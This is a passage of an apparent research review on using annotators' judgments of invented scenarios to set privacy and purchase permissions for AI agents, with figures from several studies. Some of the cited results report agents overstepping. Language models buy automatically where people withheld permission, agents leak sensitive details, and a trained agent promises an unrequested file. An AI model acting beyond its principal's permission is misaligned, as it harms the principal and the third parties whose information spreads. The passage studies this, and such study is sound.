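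| Pattern | Share | Version preferred | Rated something harmful afterwards | Typical reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28.3% | Own | Yes | Privacy |
| B | 12.7% | Own | Yes | Sounds like me |
| C | 7.3% | Own | No | Sounds like me |
| D | 21.3% | Agent's, or both | Yes | Useful detail |
| E | 19.3% | Agent's, or both | No | Useful detail |
| F | 9.7% | Varied | Yes, but had disclosed the same items | Rarely privacy |

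Only the people in pattern A cited privacy when they rejected the agent's draft. People in pattern B rejected it because it lacked their own voice. A reward model trained on these choices would learn from both groups that the agent's draft was worse, but people in pattern B might accept the same disclosure from an agent that imitated them better.

Pattern D is the biggest problem for treating approval as a judgment. These 64 people did not object to a draft, but minutes later they rated something in it as harmful. More than half had praised the draft's detail, which included the sensitive items.

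### How much harmful disclosure increased

In the study's best-known result, average harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% in the messages people wrote themselves to 55.0% in the versions they preferred. For each participant, Zhang and colleagues calculated what share of the items that person had rated as harmful appeared in a message. Participants who rated nothing as harmful scored zero. The 55.0% figure counts "both look good" as a choice of the agent's draft. If only a strict preference for the draft counts as choosing it, the figure is 38.4%.

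Counting "both" is reasonable for an agent that sends its draft unless the user objects, but less so for someone who has already written a reply and could just send it.

The published breakdown by pattern does not add up to 55.0%. Only pattern D could have raised the average much. Patterns A, B and C kept their own messages, pattern E rated nothing as harmful, and pattern F had already disclosed as much as the agent. In pattern D, harmful disclosure rose from 9.6% to 100%, so across all 300 participants the average becomes

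15.7 + (100 − 9.6) × 64/300 = 35.0%

The four unclassified participants could add at most 1.3 points. The result would be close to 55% if the 58 people in pattern E were counted as disclosing everything they considered harmful, but under the paper's definition their score is zero. By this calculation, harmful disclosure more than doubled but at most tripled.

Neither figure measures how often agents leak information in daily use, because Zhang and colleagues chose scenarios in which the agent's draft contained every sensitive item. The drafts also came from models that newer ones have long overtaken: two from GPT-3.5 and the others from GPT-4, a Llama model, Zephyr and an early Claude Sonnet. A current agent might leak less often, but it would probably also write better, and people in patterns B and C, who relied on the agent sounding wrong, might then accept its leaks.

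The harm ratings are an imperfect standard too. A list that identifies sensitive items and the people affected encourages readers to look for harm. Someone may also consider a disclosure somewhat harmful and still want to make it, as Dana might if telling Martin the reason gets the meeting moved. Participants had no chance to choose again after seeing the list. If participants in pattern D had then switched to their own messages, that would have been good evidence that they had overlooked the problem rather than accepted it.

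Another doubt is that the financial hardship on Slack belonged to a fictional character, and people may read more carefully when the hardship is their own.

### Working with an agent that acts

For *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read files, run commands and send messages. Each student gave it five tasks in a session of about 45 minutes, using invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several scales, including how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

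Students' wish to be asked averaged 4.65 for an email to a professor. It averaged between 2.40 and 2.85 for finding a payment deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking which file to hand in for a grade. The last task had the highest stakes, but the students could still check the agent's answer before acting on it, whereas the email had already been sent.

All 20 students named the missing confirmation as a risk, even though the task was to draft and send the email. One admitted telling the agent to send it but still wanted to review it first, in case some context needed adding or removing. An instruction to send a message is therefore weak evidence that the user accepts whatever it contains. Pochampally and colleagues use "delegation regret" to mean wishing that an agent had not acted without permission, even when it did the job well.

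Some of the dissatisfaction may have been about quality, since the email also got the lowest success rating, 3.70. Asking students about risk also encouraged them to name one. It is unknown whether they would still want a confirmation step after a month of daily emails.

Before the sessions, the researchers asked 64 students in a screening survey how much control they liked to keep. Of these, 42% were comfortable sharing control with a system, 33% preferred mostly manual control, and 6% preferred to delegate fully. The researchers then picked the 20 participants partly for the variety of their answers. The results report the stated preferences only for the whole group of 64 and do not compare each participant's stated preference with what that student wanted while using the agent.

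Such a comparison would also need a more specific question. A student who answers "shared control" has not said whether the agent may send an email. General willingness to delegate can even be misleading. Respondents in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* were relatively willing to automate communication, while the email was the one task for which the students strongly wanted to be asked. The two results are compatible if people want an agent to write their messages but want to press "send" themselves.

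### Private facts in a working agent's hands

The students had little to lose because the files were invented. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Matters*, came closer to a principal's situation by collecting real personal information from 450 people. Each participant supplied three facts that an agent could use in a conversation and three that it should keep from the other people in it, such as a difficulty at work they would hide from colleagues. An agent then chatted by text on each participant's behalf with simulated colleagues or relatives.

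Some agents knew all six facts, some knew only the three harmless ones, and some knew none. The agents also differed in whether they needed approval for every message, asked for it only when a detector flagged something sensitive, or sent everything automatically.

Participants worried more about privacy and trusted the agent less when it had all six personal facts than when it had none. When it had only the harmless facts, they worried about as little as when it had none, and they were most willing to use it. So what participants had marked as private beforehand still mattered to them, on average, when an agent spoke for them. The differences were smaller when the agent asked only about flagged messages, apparently because people felt more in control.

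This is encouraging for advance judgments, but the outcomes were ratings of concern, trust and willingness to use the agent, which don't show whether a particular person would still refuse to share a particular fact. The participants who had to approve every message did make that decision, so their approvals could show how often people let through a fact they had marked as private. But the colleagues were programs, so nobody at work would have learned anything from those messages.

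### Imagined and experienced failures

People who have experienced an agent's mistake may judge it differently from people who only read about it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and identified 23 kinds of failure in them, such as acting without permission or reporting work that the agent had not done. A language model turned real reports into scenarios of about 150 words. Seventy-three experienced users each rated five kinds of failure and said whether each had happened to them.

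People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less severe on a five-point scale than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. They were also more willing to keep delegating. Mittal and colleagues compare this with research on risky choices, in which people give a risk more weight when they read about it than when they learn about it from experience.

If experience causes the difference, annotators who lack it will make an agent too cautious. The earlier threshold of 90% holds if an unwanted disclosure is ten times as harmful as a question. If people who had been through such a disclosure considered it only five times as harmful, the threshold would be 80%.

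But the study did not assign failures at random. Mild failures are probably more common than serious ones, so people who had experienced one may have been thinking of a milder case than the scenario described. People who gave up on agents after a bad experience were also unlikely to be among the 73 participants, nearly all of whom delegated tasks often. The study provides almost no evidence about privacy, because only one of the 14 people who rated the exposure of information had experienced it. Most failures in the study wasted time or money, and a user can recover from those more easily than Dana can take back a diagnosis.

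The scenarios also helped participants recognise failures they had experienced. Only about half the participants described a specific failure when asked to recall one without help, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds. After they read the scenarios, every kind was familiar to at least one participant from their own experience. Excessive flattery, for example, had happened to 13 of the 16 people who rated it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A developer could use scenarios to remind people of real cases, ask whether something similar has happened to them, and analyse those answers separately.

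### The comparison that is missing

No published study seems to ask people to judge a scenario and then follow them until their own agent faces the same kind of case. Existing studies already provide most of the methods needed to run one. Researchers could recruit 300 people whose agents already send email and have them judge scenarios that vary the recipient, the type of information, the level of detail and the use of names. Half the scenarios would describe the participant writing the message and half would describe the participant's agent writing it, to test which wording better predicts participants' responses to the real cases. Participants would say separately whether the message is appropriate, whether they would want it sent, and whether they expect to approve it.

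Over the next two months, the agent would ask its principal the same questions before sending any draft that matched one of the scenarios on those features. If each agent wrote two messages a month that mentioned health, the study would collect about 1,200 decisions on health alone. For a random half of the drafts, the agent would list the personal details next to the text. If people refused more often when they saw the list, they had probably been overlooking details in the other drafts rather than accepting them.

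A random subset of participants should judge the written scenarios again after a month, to measure how much their answers vary by chance. If they repeat 80% of their answers and real decisions match the first answers 78% of the time, answers to the scenarios predict real decisions almost as well as they can. If real decisions match only 60% of the time, something about the real case has changed people's judgment.

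Judging scenarios about illness could also make people more careful with their agents afterwards, so another group should start using the agent without seeing any scenarios. When a draft message is about a friend or a sister, the principal's approval alone doesn't show that sharing the information is acceptable. The researchers would also need to recruit some of the people discussed in the drafts and ask them about the message before it is sent.

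## Letting an agent buy: role-played permission and paid choices

Dana can usually return a pair of shoes, unlike a message about her illness, which she can't take back. An agent that shops for her therefore has to consider the consequences of a mistake as well as what she likes. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) had fifteen people decide how much such an agent may do. They argue that knowing someone would like an item does not entitle an agent to buy it.

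### One pair of shoes in 18 versions

Each clothing case started from a real Amazon customer who had made the same complaint, such as one about fit, in reviews of at least two purchases. A language model turned the customer's reviews into a short profile and wrote a matching request and product. The hotel cases used complaints from Booking.com reviews, which the researchers could not link to individual guests.

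Suppose one of the customers, Dana, has complained about narrow shoes and set a limit of $100 for a pair, and her agent finds a wide sneaker. The next table shows the most favourable version of this case and the changes the researchers would make to it. The prices are invented but keep the study's proportions.

| Factor | Most favourable version | Changed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Product evidence | The product information confirms that the shoe is wide | Reviews disagree about the width, or nothing mentions it |
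| Reversibility | Returnable within 30 days, for about $8 in postage | Final sale |
| Price | $60 | $12, $35 or $90 |
| Urgency | In stock | Low stock, likely to sell out |
| Match with Dana's taste | Good | Poor |

Eight of the 18 versions changed a single factor and kept the product and request the same, so a different answer would suggest that factor was the cause. Nine others combined several changes. For example, the $12 price appeared once as an end-of-season clearance from the usual seller and once as an unexplained bargain from a new seller with no ratings. Each of the ten clothing profiles and five hotel profiles appeared in all 18 versions, for a total of 270 cases.

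Annotators treated the profile as their own and chose the most they would let the agent do without another check: "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically".

Reversibility should matter because a costlier mistake (*h*) raises the approval threshold for Dana's messages, 1 − *c*/*h*. Suppose answering a question costs Dana $1 in time (*c*). If she can return unwanted shoes for $8 in postage and $2 in trouble, the threshold is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. If the sale is final and she loses the full $60, the threshold is 1 − 1/60, or about 98%. An agent that is 95% sure Dana wants each pair should buy the returnable pair and ask about the final-sale pair, even though she likes both equally.

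### Where people agreed and where they didn't

The fifteen annotators produced 1,110 labels, about four per case. Three versions show how their answers varied:

| Version | Don't buy | Confirm first | Buy automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable | 6% | 52% | 41% |
| Poor match with taste | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Unexplained bargain, unrated seller | 39% | 37% | 24% |

Even when everything favoured the purchase, annotators usually withheld permission to buy automatically. Two annotators who judged the same case chose the same answer 51% of the time, and all the annotators on a case agreed only 20% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was about 0.25.

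Annotators agreed most about final sales, where 71% of pairs matched because nearly everyone wanted the agent to confirm first. This fits Pochampally and colleagues' finding that students who tried OpenClaw wanted confirmation mainly before an email went out. Annotators agreed least about poor matches with taste (34%) and unexplained bargains (35%), about the rate expected by chance if three answers were equally popular.

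Shimizu and colleagues think people differ on whether a poor match should stop a purchase. Some people buy things they need without caring about the style. But it is odd that in 29% of labels, annotators let an agent automatically buy something the buyer was expected to dislike. The annotators would never have to wear the shoes, so perhaps they found it hard to care about a taste that a profile had assigned to them.

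### Learning one person's limit

A single rule fitted to everyone would suit few of these people, so the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each annotator's own labels, using the factors in the case as inputs. They then tested the model on that person's remaining labels. After 30 to 40 labels, its median accuracy in predicting whether an annotator would allow an automatic purchase was 79%, with a range of 61% to 93% across annotators.

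Most labels withheld permission, so always predicting an annotator's more common answer was right 68% of the time on average. A model trained only on the other annotators' labels reached 71%. Adding the annotator's own labels improved accuracy by roughly ten points, a useful but modest gain.

The result shows more than a habit of clicking one answer. One version of the personal model scored 74% on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for permitted and withheld purchases, compared with 67% for the model based on other people. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. Shimizu and colleagues point out that purely random answers would not be predictable in this way. But nobody labelled the same case twice, so it is unknown whether an annotator would give the same answer a week later.

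When the best version of the model predicted "buy automatically", the annotator had given that answer only about 65% of the time. If the agent acted on these predictions, more than a third of its automatic purchases would lack permission, which is far too many even for shoes that Dana can return. A developer could require more certainty before each purchase, but the agent would then ask more often.

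As in the study of permissions for personal data, the figure measures only consistency within one set of invented cases. By the same formula, if role-played labels matched what people want from a real shopping agent 80% of the time, an accuracy of 79% would fall to 67% in use.

The researchers also turned each person's fitted model into a short written policy, such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and gave it to sixteen language models. Without a policy, the language models bought automatically in 39% to 87% of the cases where the annotator had withheld permission. With one, they did so in 11% to 48%. But they also missed 36% of the purchases that annotators had allowed, up from 15%. The researchers tested each policy on the same cases it came from, so these results show how well a model follows a given policy, but not whether the policy would suit new purchases.

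### Playing a shopper from a profile

The instructions told annotators to take the history, taste and spending limit from the profile, but to apply their own standard for what an agent may do. Shimizu and colleagues therefore warn against reading the labels as the limits that the real customers behind the profiles would set.

Research on perspective-taking supports that warning. *Perspective Mistaking*, by Eyal, Steffel and Epley, reports 25 experiments on whether telling people to adopt someone else's perspective helps them understand that person. According to the summary in *Perspective-taking increases emotionality and empathy but does not reduce harmful biases*, the instruction did not make people more accurate, although they felt confident that they had succeeded.

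Even people who know each other well often mispredict each other's choices. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes 16 studies of 2,595 pairs, each a patient and the surrogate who would decide if the patient could not. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical emergencies, and surrogates tried to predict their answers. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a systematic review that put surrogates' accuracy at 68%. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not significantly improve accuracy. An annotator who has read a few lines about a customer is unlikely to predict that customer's choices more accurately.

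The annotators only had to apply their own standard, which should be easier, but that standard may depend on facts about their own lives that the profile replaced. Someone who would let an agent spend $60 of a stranger's clothing budget may be stricter with money they need for their own rent. A better test would use the annotators' own purchase histories and spending limits, as Shimizu and colleagues suggest for future work.

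### Two annotators who were also authors

One author labelled all 270 cases, and another annotator labelled 60 before joining the project. Together they supplied 30% of the labels. Both finished before seeing any results, and the cards did not name the factors. But anyone who labels 18 versions of the same product will probably notice what changes and may start applying a rule.

Removing the two authors from the fifteen annotators changes some results very little. Alpha falls from 0.25 to 0.23, and the share of labels that withhold permission in the most favourable version falls from 59% to 56%. The gap between hotels and clothing changes more, shrinking from 25 percentage points to 14. With all fifteen annotators, 50% of hotel labels and 25% of clothing labels allowed an automatic purchase, compared with 41% and 27% without the two authors.

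The finding that a personal limit does not transfer between kinds of purchase rests entirely on one author, who labelled every case. Models trained on this author's labels for clothing or hotels were right about 83% to 91% of the time on other cases of the same kind. When tested on the other kind, they were right only 31% to 32% of the time, about as often as a random guess among three answers.

Shimizu and colleagues conclude that the same factors matter in both domains but that a person's sensitivity to them differs. The author may instead simply be more willing to let an agent book hotels. Then a model trained on clothing would refuse too many hotels even if the author reacted to a final sale the same way in both domains, and a developer could correct the overall refusal rate with a few hotel labels. If the effects of the factors differ, the agent needs to learn each domain separately.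 The published accuracies don't distinguish between these explanations, and one person's answers can't show which is more common.

### Does the Swiss validation support these labels?

Shimizu and colleagues defend their use of invented cases by citing the Swiss citizenship study, which they note gives the strongest support to paired designs. But their main labels come from single cards, and single formats were among the weaker ones in the Swiss study. They also asked annotators which of two cases needed more caution, but agreement on that question was only slightly higher (alpha of about 0.30).

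The choice of annotators weakens the comparison further. Fourteen of them came from the researchers' professional and academic network, whereas the Swiss survey worked when its respondents resembled the voters and failed with a university sample. The Swiss researchers also compared group averages, so their success is little evidence that such a survey can predict one person's limit. It is some evidence that a well-designed set of cases can reveal which factors matter to a population, and Shimizu and colleagues say they interpret only the direction and order of the effects. But their estimates of how often language models overstep also depend on the overall level of permission, and the Swiss survey got the overall level wrong.

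### How many people would let an agent buy?

Shimizu and colleagues also cite a survey of 25,590 people, about three quarters of whom were willing to hand routine shopping chores to an agent, while only around a tenth would let it complete a purchase by itself. They took the figures from a news article. The original is Wright, Oteh and colleagues (2026), in *Talk to my AI agent*, a report by the consultancy Accenture on consumers in 16 countries, and its categories are more specific:

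| What the agent may do | Would allow it |
|---|---|
| Carry out specific instructions, such as returning shoes or renewing a subscription | 74% |
| Choose a product within set limits, but wait for approval before payment | 32% |
| Start and complete purchases within set limits | 9% |

The 74% therefore includes people who would let an agent organise a return but not choose a shirt. Gartner's *Survey Finds Consumers Want AI Shopping Help, But Not AI Purchase Decisions* (2026) found that at most 11% of 322 American consumers would let AI make purchase decisions, even for household supplies. The two surveys agree about the level of willingness, but neither compared the answers with real purchases, so both could be wrong in the same way.

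Shimizu and colleagues describe their annotators' caution as in line with the survey's 9%. Most people withheld permission in both studies, but in the most favourable version, 41% of labels allowed an automatic purchase, more than four times the survey's share. Wright and colleagues found that only 7% to 8% were open to autonomous purchases of hotels and flights, and of fashion and similar goods.

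A general question may make people think of everything that could go wrong, whereas on the card the item is in stock, returnable and within the limit. If so, answers about the card are closer to what an agent needs to know, because Dana's agent has to decide about a particular pair of shoes. But the annotators may also have been more comfortable with technology than the general public, or more generous because the money was imaginary.

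The wording of a general question can also give very different impressions of the same people. In the Accenture survey, 74% said they would trust an AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them. This is consistent with the 9%, since someone can prefer an agent to a friend and still not want either to buy things unsupervised. But a developer who read only one of these figures would build a very different agent from a developer who read only the other.

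### What "ask me first" leaves open

About half of the annotators' labels were "confirm first". Shimizu and colleagues compare this with Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 35 people wrote standing rules for a simulated assistant before supervising it. Thirty-one of them chose "ask" for spending money.

During the simulated day, the assistant proposed buying travel insurance for $12 and an airport lounge pass for $25, neither of which anyone had requested. Of the 31 people with an "ask" rule, 19 approved the insurance and 19 approved the pass. In a separate group of 34 people who had no rules and decided on each action individually, only 12 approved the insurance and 11 approved the pass. People who choose "ask" are therefore not necessarily reluctant to buy.

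It is unclear why the first group approved more. Leaving out the four people with a different rule explains little of the gap. Even if all four had been included and had refused, the approval rate for each purchase would have been 54%, compared with 35% and 32% in the other group. The groups are too small to rely on either purchase alone, but the same difference appeared for all seven unrequested actions in the study. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already been careful.

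Yan's study also allows a rare comparison between people's scenario answers and their later decisions. Before the simulated day, participants judged general cases, including an assistant that decides to buy "an optional add-on or pass you didn't ask for". The assistant later asked them about 56 unrequested actions of kinds they had said it should "never" take on its own. They approved 24 (43%).

Some of these people may have changed their minds when they saw a concrete proposal costing $12. Others may have objected only to the assistant acting alone, so approving its request was consistent with their first answer. The 56 decisions also exclude people who turned "never" into a standing rule, because the assistant did not ask them, so the figure probably overstates how easily people abandon a firm refusal. Participants also found it easier to approve purchases because they were not spending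 their own money.

A "confirm first" label gives a developer good reason to have the agent ask before buying. It does not predict what the person will answer, and an agent that learns from the label also needs the answers people give when asked.

### Paid choices and written instructions

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang let an agent make decisions that could cost people real money. Their 267 American participants first chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They then made their own choices in 13 new pairs. The researchers had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 predict these new choices from different kinds of information:

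| Information about the participant | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| The 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the earlier choices | 73% |

Each participant's bonus depended on one lottery, which either the participant or one of the agents might have chosen. Participants therefore had a financial reason to choose sincerely and to write clear instructions.

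The difference between instructions and choices is statistically reliable but amounts to about 0.4 decisions out of 13. The result matters in practice because the choices took little effort to collect. Two difficult ones were enough to match the written instructions on average. Two easy ones gave only 68%, presumably because most people answer easy questions the same way.

Written instructions can work as well as choices if they contain the right information, as Claude's own descriptions did. People seem to struggle to put their preferences into words, perhaps partly because their choices don't follow a simple rule. Suppose someone prefers $10 for certain to an 80% chance of $14, but prefers a 20% chance of $14 to a 25% chance of $10. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so standard economic theory predicts the same preference in both. Many people switch,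 and someone who does might honestly write "take the safer option", which would lead the agent to choose wrongly in the second pair. Ellis and Huang found that each additional reversal of this kind was associated with accuracy 4.1 percentage points lower for instructions and 2.6 points lower for choices.

Choices worked better than instructions for only 46% of participants. Instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants were poor judges of which agent suited them, and they greatly overestimated the difference between the two agents. Giving an agent both choices and instructions does not avoid the problem. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time, so the outcome depended partly on which model the person was using.

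People may also misjudge which features of a situation influence them. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of invented email tasks and asked which one they would rather have AI help with. Afterwards, participants ranked urgency as the most important factor on average, but it had no detectable effect on their choices. The effort of writing the email had the largest effect. Predictions based on participants' rankings were right 57.7% of the time, slightly less often than predictions that weighted every factor equally (58.9%).

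Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of people's preferences, which is too strong. Participants ranked urgency and effort as almost equally important, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, and their choices were hypothetical. The result is still a reason to ask people to judge varied cases rather than ask them which factors matter, which is one argument for the labels that Shimizu and colleagues collected.

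The lottery experiment's payment method could make such labels more informative. Participants would judge offers for things they actually need, with a real budget, knowing that the researchers would carry out one of their answers, chosen at random. If that answer was "Buy automatically", they would receive the product and the money would be spent. If it was "Confirm first", they would get a message at an inconvenient moment during the following week and lose the offer if they ignored it. Choosing to be asked would then have drawbacks, as it does with a real agent.

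### Why lotteries test preferences and not norms

An agent's choices between lotteries are easy to score because only the participant's wishes matter. There is no shared standard for whether someone should take $10 for certain or gamble on $14, and the choice affects nobody else. The agent succeeds if it picks what the participant would have picked.

The experiment also does not test permission. Participants knew that an agent would choose for them, and the agent could not ask them first. Their choices show which lottery they wanted, but not whether they would have let an agent decide about larger sums without checking with them.

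Choices are a less reliable guide when a norm is involved. In Krupka and Weber's sharing games, most players kept more than half of the money, although raters called an equal split very appropriate. An agent trained on the players' choices would have learned what they wanted but not the norm.

The same could happen when an agent shops. Suppose Dana pays for her sneakers from an account she shares with her partner. The agent might be able to predict from her past orders exactly which pair she would choose, and from her labels that she would let it spend $90 without asking. But neither the orders nor the labels would show whether her partner considers that an appropriate use of their money.

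## PrivacyAlign: training agents on judgments of invented scenarios

The shopping labels served mainly to measure how often language models overstep. Tamber and colleagues also used judgments of invented scenarios to train agents. Their dataset, PrivacyAlign, contains 1,350 pairs of messages that AI agents wrote in such scenarios, with 3,516 annotations from 599 people. An agent trained on it learns to write the kind of message annotators preferred, so any difference between their judgments and those of real principals can carry over into its behaviour.

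### From a first name to two messages

Three large language models wrote the scenarios without any human examples. Each scenario began with a random first name from American baby-name records. A model added a profile, a story of three to five sentences, an instruction to the agent, and lists of the details that were sensitive or relevant to the task. It also invented a record of the agent's work so far, with 3 to 14 tool calls (such as calendar searches) and 5 to 10 remembered facts about the user. All three models tended to write medical stories when their subjects weren't limited, so the researchers capped every subject area at a quarter of the dataset.

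An ordinary agent then attempted each task, and the researchers kept only the scenarios in which a model judged that the agent had leaked something. Next, the three models wrote candidate messages and judged one another's messages. The researchers kept a pair only if all three models found both messages sensible, all three agreed that at least one leaked, and most agreed on which was better.

This filter removes close calls, on which the models disagree. It also removes scenarios in which some of the models miss the only leak. Annotators can overrule the models on the remaining pairs, but they never see the discarded ones.

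### What the annotators judged

In one scenario, an aid worker asks her agent to email a logistics officer a list of households that need extra rations, with their family sizes and registration numbers. Three annotators compared a message containing only that information with one that added medical notes about malnourished children and a mother's swollen legs. All three preferred the message without the notes.

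Each annotator judged six pairs of messages. For each pair, they marked leaks and omissions, chose the better message and explained their choice. They then saw a model's list of the differences between the two messages and could revise their answers.

Annotators did not see the agent's tool calls or memories, so they could usually tell that one message left out a necessary fact only if the other message included it.

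The stories also steered the answers. In one about a boy's eye test, the agent is writing to the assistant principal, and the story mentions information in the boy's medical record that "must not reach school administration". A note on the page warned annotators that stories might frame details as sensitive and asked them to use their own judgment. But annotators who simply repeat the story's framing will agree with each other, and their agreement won't show what they themselves think is appropriate to share.

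The researchers told annotators to put privacy first when choosing between messages. If someone preferred the only message they had marked as leaking, the interface showed a warning, which they could dismiss. The warning is a sensible way to catch slips, but Dana's agent has to learn how much usefulness justifies a small disclosure, and the researchers had partly decided that before the annotators made their choices.

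### Why agreement on omissions was so low

| Judgment | Pairs of annotators who agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which message is better | 78.1% | 0.61 |
| Does this message leak? | 78.4% | 0.56 |
| Does this message omit something relevant? | 75.8% | 0.12 |

The last two rows have similar rates of agreement but very different kappas, because kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

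kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Annotators marked an omission in only 16.5% of messages. Two people who each marked 16.5% of messages at random would agree 72.4% of the time (0.165² + 0.835²), mostly because neither had marked anything. The annotators agreed 75.8% of the time, which is barely higher. Chance agreement is lower for leaks, at about 51%, because annotators marked them in about 58% of messages.

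Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa largely to the rarity of omissions, and the arithmetic supports this. But the low kappa also reflects real disagreement. The same figures imply that when one annotator marked an omission, a second marked one in the same message only about 27% of the time, compared with about 81% for leaks.

Agreement on leaks was higher than the 59% in Guo and colleagues' study of disclosure boundaries. Their participants said whether they would feel comfortable with a message, which is a more personal question than whether it leaks. PrivacyAlign's filter had also removed many of the cases people would be most likely to disagree on.

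### Two ways to turn labels into a reward

During training, the agent writes four messages for each scenario. A language model compares every pair and gives each comparison a score from −2 to +2. A message's reward is its average score against the other three, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a reward of 1. Training makes the agent more likely to write messages whose reward is above the average for their group.

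In one version, the model that makes the comparisons, called the judge, receives the agent's full record and the human annotations for the same scenario, including the written explanations. Its instructions describe the annotations as guidance, since annotators may disagree or miss things. The judge is a fixed copy of the agent from the start of training, so the agent cannot improve merely by imitating a stronger model.

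The other version first trains a reward model on the 1,150 training scenarios to predict which message annotators preferred and which messages they marked as leaking. The reward model then scores new messages without using any annotations. Tamber and colleagues left omission labels out of this training because they considered the labels too rare to be useful.

The best reward model correctly predicted annotators' preferences in 83% of test pairs after training, up from 52% before. This accuracy measures how well the model imitates the annotators, not whether the annotators judged as a principal would.

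An agent could avoid leaks by writing almost nothing, so the researchers subtracted points from any message shorter than half the average length of the two messages that annotators had judged.

### Results for one small model

Tamber and colleagues trained three small models, including Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters. Two larger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the human annotations for 200 test scenarios and judged the agent's new messages. The table also includes CI-RL, an earlier method that uses no human labels. It rewards or penalises a message depending on whether it contains particular strings of text.

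| Reward used to train Nemotron | Messages that leak | Messages that omit | Messages that do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge that reads annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

Both rewards based on human labels roughly halved the share of messages that leaked. With the trained reward model, however, the agent did this partly by withholding information the task needed, and omissions rose by nine points. When the prompt also included an instruction to consider what was appropriate for the recipient, leaks fell to 18.1% but omissions reached 69.9%. The length penalty did not prevent this, because a message can be long enough and still lack a fact the recipient needs.

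Tamber and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned to focus on leaks far more than on omissions. It had no omission labels, and its preference labels came from people who were told to put privacy first.

A developer who measured only leaks would have picked the trained reward model, which did better on that measure by less than a point. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) warns of this mistake in its work on testing agents for data leakage, noting that an agent that fails at its task may look safe because it discloses nothing.

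In a summary posted with the paper, Tamber and colleagues write that models "leak much less while still sharing what the task needs", but the results support only the claim about leaks. Even after training with the judge that reads annotations, 51% of Nemotron's messages omitted something relevant, only two points fewer than before. Omissions rose by 2.5 and 7.6 points for the other two models trained this way.

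The two labels also don't cover some faults. In one test scenario, a manager wants to tell the head of human resources, in general terms, why an employee is absent. The record shows that the employee is in a safehouse under police protection after testifying in court. Gemini 3.1 Pro revealed this. The trained Nemotron wrote that he was out for "a personal reason", which Tamber and colleagues present as a success. But it also promised to follow up with "the full file", which the manager had not asked for. This promise is neither a leak nor an omission, so an agent could keep making such promises without losing credit for a clean message.

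### Who checked the judgments?

Tamber and colleagues labelled 30 of the test scenarios and treated their own labels as the standard. The annotators' majority answer agreed with those labels with a kappa of 0.62 on leaks and 0.39 on omissions. Four language models acting as judges averaged 0.45 on leaks when they saw no annotations and 0.54 when they saw annotations for the other message in the pair, which is the test condition closest to how the judge works during training.

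The thirty scenarios contain only 60 messages, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.62 is roughly 0.4 to 0.8. The sample is too small to show that the annotators did better than the judges or that the annotations improved the judges' answers.

The annotations also made the judges agree more with each other, raising their average kappa on leaks from 0.47 to 0.71. This is weak evidence that the annotations were right, because judges who all read the same mistaken annotations would probably agree more too.

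The researchers checked the judges against the annotators, and both against their own judgments, so every comparison was between outsiders. Nobody involved was judging a message that an agent had written to their own colleague about their own life. The principals in the scenarios don't exist, so nobody could ask them. The 0.62 shows that annotators understood the task much as the researchers did, but not that a principal would agree with either.

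Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, ran similar checks on a test of workplace agents. Each of its 125 scenarios contains items the agent should pass on and items it should withhold. Three office employees reviewed 25 scenarios and rated their plausibility at 4.88 out of 5 on average. Each employee's judgments of what was appropriate to share matched the model-written labels for between 82.5% and 95% of the items. Agreement among the three employees had a kappa of 0.685.

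The plausibility rating shows that the scenarios resemble office life. But the German employers also judged realistic applications, and their answers still did not reveal the penalty for a Turkish name. The agreement is also partly due to how the researchers built the test. Before the employees saw the items, a model classified each one without seeing its intended label and rewrote those it classified differently from the label, which would have removed many ambiguous items. When unsure, the employees were supposed to fall back on typical company norms, so their answers may describe those norms well but still be a poor guide to what a particular manager wants.

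For example, in one of the test's instructions, a manager asks an agent to send an employee feedback on his code and to mention that the manager is considering delaying his promotion. Fu and colleagues use such instructions to see whether agents give way under pressure. They count any disclosure of a sensitive item as leakage, so an agent that did what the manager asked would apparently fail. Many people would agree that the manager shouldn't have asked, but if the agent left out the promotion, the manager would still think it had ignored an instruction.

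### How an error in the labels reaches the agent

Reward models usually rest on the assumption that the chance of someone preferring message A to message B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that, under this assumption, comparisons reveal scores only up to a constant, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged. It also doesn't change which behaviour is best.

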